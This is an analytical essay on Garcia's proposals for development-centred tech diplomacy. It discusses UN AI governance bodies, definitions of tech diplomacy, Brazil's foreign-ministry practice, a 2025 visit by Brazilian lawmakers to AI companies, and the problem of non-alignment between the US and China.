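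He wants that forum to be open to companies, researchers and civil society, and he calls the goal "co-governance". He cites the statement from NETmundial+10, a meeting on internet governance held in São Paulo in April 2024, as a model of broad participation. He does not say whether companies should be able to vote or only to speak. Natorski, who observed UN debates and other international AI meetings until mid-2025, found that non-state groups take part widely but that states still decide the agenda, the text and how to implement it. Garcia, who wants states involved, would probably leave those decisions to them.

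### The Global Digital Compact and the new UN bodies

Garcia is most enthusiastic about the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. He calls its results "particularly fruitful", lists a dozen of its principles, and says that developing countries were actively involved at every stage. He values the process as much as the text, which is consistent with his argument about consent. But he was writing as an official of one of the negotiating governments, and he does not ask what any state now has to do differently under the Compact, which is not legally binding.

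Bremmer and Schaake (2024) were equally pleased with the Compact, writing that it proved there was still hope for multilateralism. Ian Bremmer sat on the executive committee of the UN's AI advisory body, so he was not impartial either. Brazil's official position is close to Garcia's. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira called for international governance that would involve the UN and properly represent developing countries (O Mundo Diplomático).

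In the Compact, governments promised an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. They created both in 2025 and limited their scope to non-military uses of AI. Garcia had finished revising his article that March, and he does not appear to have published an assessment of either body.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is meant to give governments evidence for policy. At its first meeting, Guterres told the members that they came from diverse regions and disciplines, according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*. This diversity partly meets Garcia's demand for representation. The panel could also help governments that have no AI specialists and otherwise depend on what companies choose to tell them. However, it does not supply computing power or money, and the United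 States voted against the list of members when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, comes closest to the forum Garcia describes, since all UN members can take part, whatever their political system, and companies and civil society can contribute. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, calls it a test of whether the multilateral system can establish legitimate and inclusive oversight, and warns that failure could speed up the fragmentation of rules. But the Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its remit excludes military AI, the danger Garcia has written about most.

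The Dialogue was also slow to arrive, opening almost three years after the UN's advisory body began work in October 2023. Companies released several generations of AI models in that time. The advisory body took eleven months to propose a policy dialogue with two meetings a year, and governments settled on one. In January 2026, six months before the first session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) was still proposing a roadmap for the Dialogue. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that advances in agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were rapidly outpacing governance. Garcia says he would welcome "agile governance", but he does not explain how an organisation of 193 governments could achieve it.

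## What does he think developing countries' diplomats should do about technology?

Garcia wants developing countries to make technology a main subject of their foreign policy and to judge it by what it does for development. He advises them to appoint a technology envoy, build a team of specialists and write a strategy. Brazil has the staff to do all this. A small foreign ministry could do some of it cheaply but, acting alone, would probably gain little influence over technology companies.

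### The first technology ambassadors

In 2017, Denmark appointed Casper Klynge as the world's first technology ambassador, with offices in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. Jeppe Kofod, then Denmark's foreign minister, said that democratic governments should set limits for the technology industry, rather than the other way around.

By early 2023 the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 70 consulates and around 20 formal or acting technology envoys, according to Buckup and Canazza's World Economic Forum article, *What is tech diplomacy and why does it matter?* Few came from poor countries. In *Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area*, Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted 43 outposts from Europe and 14 from the Asia-Pacific region. In *Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy*, Cheney (2022) reported that interest was growing elsewhere, and that Senegal, Pakistan,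 Guatemala and Chile were all considering a post of their own.

### Garcia's definition

Diplomats and scholars used several names for this work, often interchangeably. In his 2022 essay for Beyond the Horizon, Garcia tried to separate them:

- *E-diplomacy* is the use of electronic tools, such as social media and video calls, for diplomatic work.
- *Cyber diplomacy* deals with security online, for example rules against attacks on power grids.
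- *Digital diplomacy* covers both the tools and internet policy, including privacy, disinformation and data that crosses borders.
- *Tech diplomacy* includes all of these and adds other technologies, such as AI, semiconductors and synthetic biology.

He defines tech diplomacy as the conduct of international relations, dialogue and negotiation on "global digital policy and emerging technological issues". The parties can be states, companies, civil society or other groups.

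Garcia argues that diplomacy is older than the state, though many diplomats would reserve the word for dealings between states. Following the scholar Paul Sharp, he says diplomacy exists wherever people live in separate groups, and he traces it back to meetings between bands of Palaeolithic hunter-gatherers. On this view, a consul who negotiates with a chip company is practising diplomacy.

The scheme is not quite consistent. Tech diplomacy is defined by its subject matter, so an embassy that promotes coffee on Instagram is not practising it. But using Instagram this way is e-diplomacy, which Garcia counts as part of tech diplomacy.

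Buckup and Canazza used the definition anyway, as did *Techdiplomacy in the Indo-Pacific*, a training module from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which warns that the concept is not well defined. In *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, their introduction to the *Global Policy* special issue that includes Garcia's article, Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) call the definition a "valuable first attempt" with room for improvement. They stress that tech diplomacy changes constantly with the technology. They also stress that it is *polylateral*, meaning that companies, scientists and others take part alongside states, though Garcia's wording already covers this.

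Their more useful addition is *innovation power*, the ability to create new technology, regulate it and bring it into diplomacy. Garcia's definition covers the parties and the subjects, but not what the parties are competing for. Most developing countries have very little innovation power, which helps explain why he cares so much about who else benefits from it.

Ittelson and Rauchbauer treat tech diplomacy as part of digital diplomacy, whereas Garcia treats digital diplomacy as part of tech diplomacy. This can matter in practice, because a ministry that thinks of technology as a security problem will probably give tech diplomacy to its security specialists. Australia's 2021 strategy uses "cyber" 479 times and "tech" 40 times, and the title of the country's ambassador puts cyber affairs first. Denmark's much shorter strategy uses "tech" 77 times and "cyber" 13 times.

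### Development instead of a contest between blocs

In the 2025 article, Garcia says that like-minded countries worried about authoritarian governments were the first to practice tech diplomacy in San Francisco. He cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* as an example of the same outlook. The book describes a race between the United States and China for data, computing power, talent and capable institutions, as part of a larger confrontation between democracies and autocracies.

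Garcia objects that this contest has little to do with what most countries need. A government whose villages lack reliable electricity has more urgent concerns than who leads in AI. The contest can also harm developing countries. Many in Africa and Southeast Asia turned to China for 5G networks because the equipment was affordable and came with investment. Garcia warns that if they align too closely with China, the United States may impose sanctions or cut off access to its markets and technology.

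A country's political system affects how it uses technology. A government can use the same cameras and software to find stolen cars or follow journalists, though courts and voters may restrain it. Garcia calls for policies on human rights, privacy and data protection, but says little about governments in the Global South that might use imported technology against their own citizens.

The obstacles he lists for poor countries reinforce one another. Building networks in rural areas costs a lot and earns little, so many places stay offline. Firms there cannot compete in the global market, and people miss out on education and healthcare. Underfunded schools train too few specialists, and many of them emigrate. People then rely on products that foreign companies designed for other markets, while their own countries supply data and raw materials.

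Garcia instead proposes a *development-centred tech diplomacy*, which puts wide access, fair distribution of benefits, national priorities and local ownership first. It would, for instance, support AI research in a country's own languages even if the resulting model never rivalled the best American one.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a foreign company offers a whole country cheap internet access on condition that the company keeps the data. This would provide wide access but no local ownership, and Garcia doesn't say which should come first.

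### Digital First

Garcia's name for the resulting policy is *Digital First*. It would make technology part of a country's diplomacy in general and link it to climate policy, with the aim of a "green-digital" economy. He credits the three practical steps to Erzse and Garson, who wrote the Tony Blair Institute's *A Leaders’ Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022):

1. Appoint a technology ambassador or envoy with a global mandate, who also works closely with scientists and companies at home.
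2. Build a core team of specialists at headquarters and send technology diplomats to the places abroad where they are most useful.
3. Write a technology strategy for foreign policy that the whole government can follow.

Garcia also borrows the guide's view that a government must be able to anticipate technological change, coordinate its positions, and know what it wants. The guide's concern is the fragmentation of the "free, open internet", and Garcia adapts its advice to development.

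A poor country should probably start with the third step, because an envoy without an agreed national position can meet executives but has nothing specific to ask them for. Garcia partly allows for this, since he also wants governments to assess their capabilities and needs with companies and civil society.

Some of his other advice requires no new posts. Citing his *AI Diplomacy: Five Recommendations to Developing Countries*, he suggests raising technology in bilateral meetings, coordinating policy with neighbours and taking a lead on international norms. He also wants diplomats to learn the basics of technology when they enter the service. In the 2022 *CEBRI-Journal* article, Garcia suggested they could use language models for their telegrams and reports, and algorithms to map how countries vote in international organisations. For a ministry with ten diplomats, such tools might help more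 than an envoy would.

The 2025 article offers principles and examples but no measured results. Garcia does not compare countries with and without technology envoys, so readers cannot tell whether the envoys brought more investment, better internet access or better rules.

### Brazil as the example

In the *CEBRI-Journal* article, Garcia explains why he thinks Brazil needs such a policy. The country's manufacturing fell from 27.3% of the economy in 1986 to 11.3% in 2018, which he calls "a tragic combination of late industrialization and early deindustrialization". He argues that unless Brazil develops its own skills in new technologies, it will depend on foreign suppliers and be exposed to pressure from the rivalry between the United States and China. He wants its diplomats to work with the start-ups and entrepreneurs who could make the economy more productive.

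In 2025 he applied the same diagnosis to developing countries in general. It fits many of them less well than it fits Brazil; Guinea, for example, where he had lived, never had much manufacturing to lose.

Garcia was deputy consul general in San Francisco, a post to which the ministry attached the role of technology envoy. Buckup and Canazza call him Brazil's "Tech Ambassador", but his mandate covered only the Bay Area, and he later recommended a global one. He took part in the Tech Diplomacy Network, where diplomats in the area compare their methods. His 2022 and 2025 texts describe a tech diplomat's work there but not what Brazil gained from it.

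In September 2021, Brazil's foreign ministry set up an informal network of more than sixty diplomats interested in digital governance, with groups on cybersecurity, AI, the internet and e-government. By 2023 it had 55 technology sections in its embassies and consulates, which promote Brazil as an innovative country, attract investment and help its start-ups expand abroad. Garcia gave the number as 65 in his 2025 talk to ABES. In the same talk, he described a Brazilian move from tech diplomacy to *innovation diplomacy*, which is meant to put economic, social and technological development at the centre.

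The change of name also marks a move towards trade promotion. Companies told Ittelson and Rauchbauer that they did not regard trade and investment as part of tech diplomacy. Innovation diplomacy could help a software firm in São Paulo fairly soon, but it would take much longer to help a family in the Amazon with no internet connection. Garcia's article is at least as concerned with people like that family.

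The Brazilian government also used its 2024 presidency of the G20 to raise these subjects. The group's digital economy talks focused on AI, internet connectivity, reliable information online and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). On AI, Brazil asked how developing countries could gain access to it when a few actors control the data and infrastructure, and how AI systems could reflect more languages and cultures. Garcia does not say what part he played or what other members did as a result.

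*O plano do Itamaraty para o xadrez global das big techs* (Silva, 2026) reports that the ministry adopted new internal rules in September 2026. Its Digital Affairs Division now coordinates Brazil's position in the G20, the OECD and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), while a separate branch handles trade negotiations. This arrangement resembles the specialist team in Garcia's second step, but it splits the subject between two offices, which will have to agree before Brazil can present a single position. Garcia's published texts do not propose this split.

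### What a small ministry can afford

The leading examples are expensive, and a ministry that struggles to staff its embassies cannot copy them. France had 30 diplomats on its technology team when Ittelson and Rauchbauer wrote. Switzerland had five full-time staff in its digital division at home, an ambassador in San Francisco and a network of more than 30 other posts.

A developing country could follow Brazil's cheaper arrangement and add the envoy's role to an existing job, or it could share an office, as the EU's envoy does at the Irish consulate. Several Caribbean or West African countries could perhaps share one envoy. These options are compatible with Garcia's advice that governments consider using the structures they already have. In 2022 he also expected diplomats to do routine business online and travel mainly for hard negotiations.

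For many small countries, one more specialist in Geneva may be a more useful start than an office in San Francisco. Ittelson and Rauchbauer cite a finding that half of all discussions on digital policy take place in Geneva, where 180 permanent missions already operate. Finding that specialist may be harder than funding the post, because the emigration Garcia describes also takes away people who could advise the government.

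### Access to companies and influence over them

Ittelson and Rauchbauer interviewed 37 tech diplomats and company staff who deal with them. The companies liked having a single Danish ambassador to call. But they said some local diplomats had little say in their own capitals, and some companies saw governments mainly as customers. Ittelson and Rauchbauer conclude that the discussions with global impact happen in New York, Geneva, Washington and Brussels.

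A telegram from the Brazilian Consulate General in San Francisco (2025), which the consul-general signed after Garcia had left, shows in detail what access can bring. In September 2025, members of Brazil's congressional committee on AI, including its chair and rapporteur, spent four days visiting companies. They met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and teams from Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia and others.

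Several companies used the meetings to advise Brazil on law and policy. Apple warned against copying Europe's rules for large platforms. Anthropic suggested that Brazil legislate where no existing agency was in charge, and require developers to test models for dangerous behaviour before selling them. Nvidia recommended keeping government data in the country, which would also create demand for data centres that use its chips. The telegram does not record any company agreeing to change a product or a price for Brazil.

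The lawmakers still found a session on audits and transparency at Credo AI, a start-up, particularly useful for revising the AI bill. The consulate compared what the companies had told the lawmakers and concluded that a legal duty to test models would not keep OpenAI or Anthropic out of the Brazilian market. It then sent an account of the visit to the other Brazilian posts with technology sections, so diplomats in dozens of cities could learn from it.

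Brazil got this attention partly because the companies thought its law might become a model for other emerging markets. A small island state has no such advantage. ASPI says such countries first have to convince companies that they are worth investments such as undersea cables. They would have more to offer if they negotiated as a region, so Garcia's advice to coordinate with neighbours is more useful to them than his advice on envoys.

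### Non-alignment with two main suppliers

Garcia wants tech diplomacy to move towards a "more neutral, non-aligned mindset". A government can refuse to side politically with the United States or China, but technical independence is much harder because American and Chinese companies dominate cloud services and advanced AI models, and the United States can restrict the export of many of the best chips. A country that buys Chinese networks and American cloud services may be unable to replace either supplier quickly, so both foreign governments could put pressure on it.

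Vera (2026), in *Geopolitics and Technology*, discusses Garcia's argument from the perspective of peripheral countries, with particular attention to technical standards. Once a country has adopted one side's standard, switching can be costly. An alliance with a technological power may bring money and knowledge, but it may also lock the weaker country into an unequal relationship.

In the ABES talk, Garcia called for a "competitive and open" digital sovereignty. He wants Brazil to strengthen its own abilities through foreign partnerships without closing its market or trying to make everything itself. Vera makes a similar aim explicit by adding *technological capacity-building* to a list of the kinds of tech diplomacy. Such capacity-building includes negotiating for technology transfer, finance and foreign investment that build up domestic industry. This suggests judging any deal by whether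 the country can afterwards do something it could not do before. A data centre deal would meet that standard if it included training local engineers to run the centre, but might not if it only provided computing time for rent.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is less worried about dependence. He told the delegation of Brazilian lawmakers that only two or three developers of the leading AI models would survive. He did not think this would be a problem for countries without such models, and compared it to mobile phones, where Apple and Google control the operating systems. The next day, Apple told the same lawmakers that rules forcing it to open its systems to other companies could prevent it from launching some features. Brazil can still pass such a law, but a supplier that is hard to replace can respond by withholding its products.

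Garcia's own history of Brazil suggests that a country can still make modest use of the rivalry between the powers, by looking for deals whose benefits continue after the bargaining ends. He is right that Brazil's bargaining during the Second World War could not last, but the steelworks it obtained that way began production after the war had ended.
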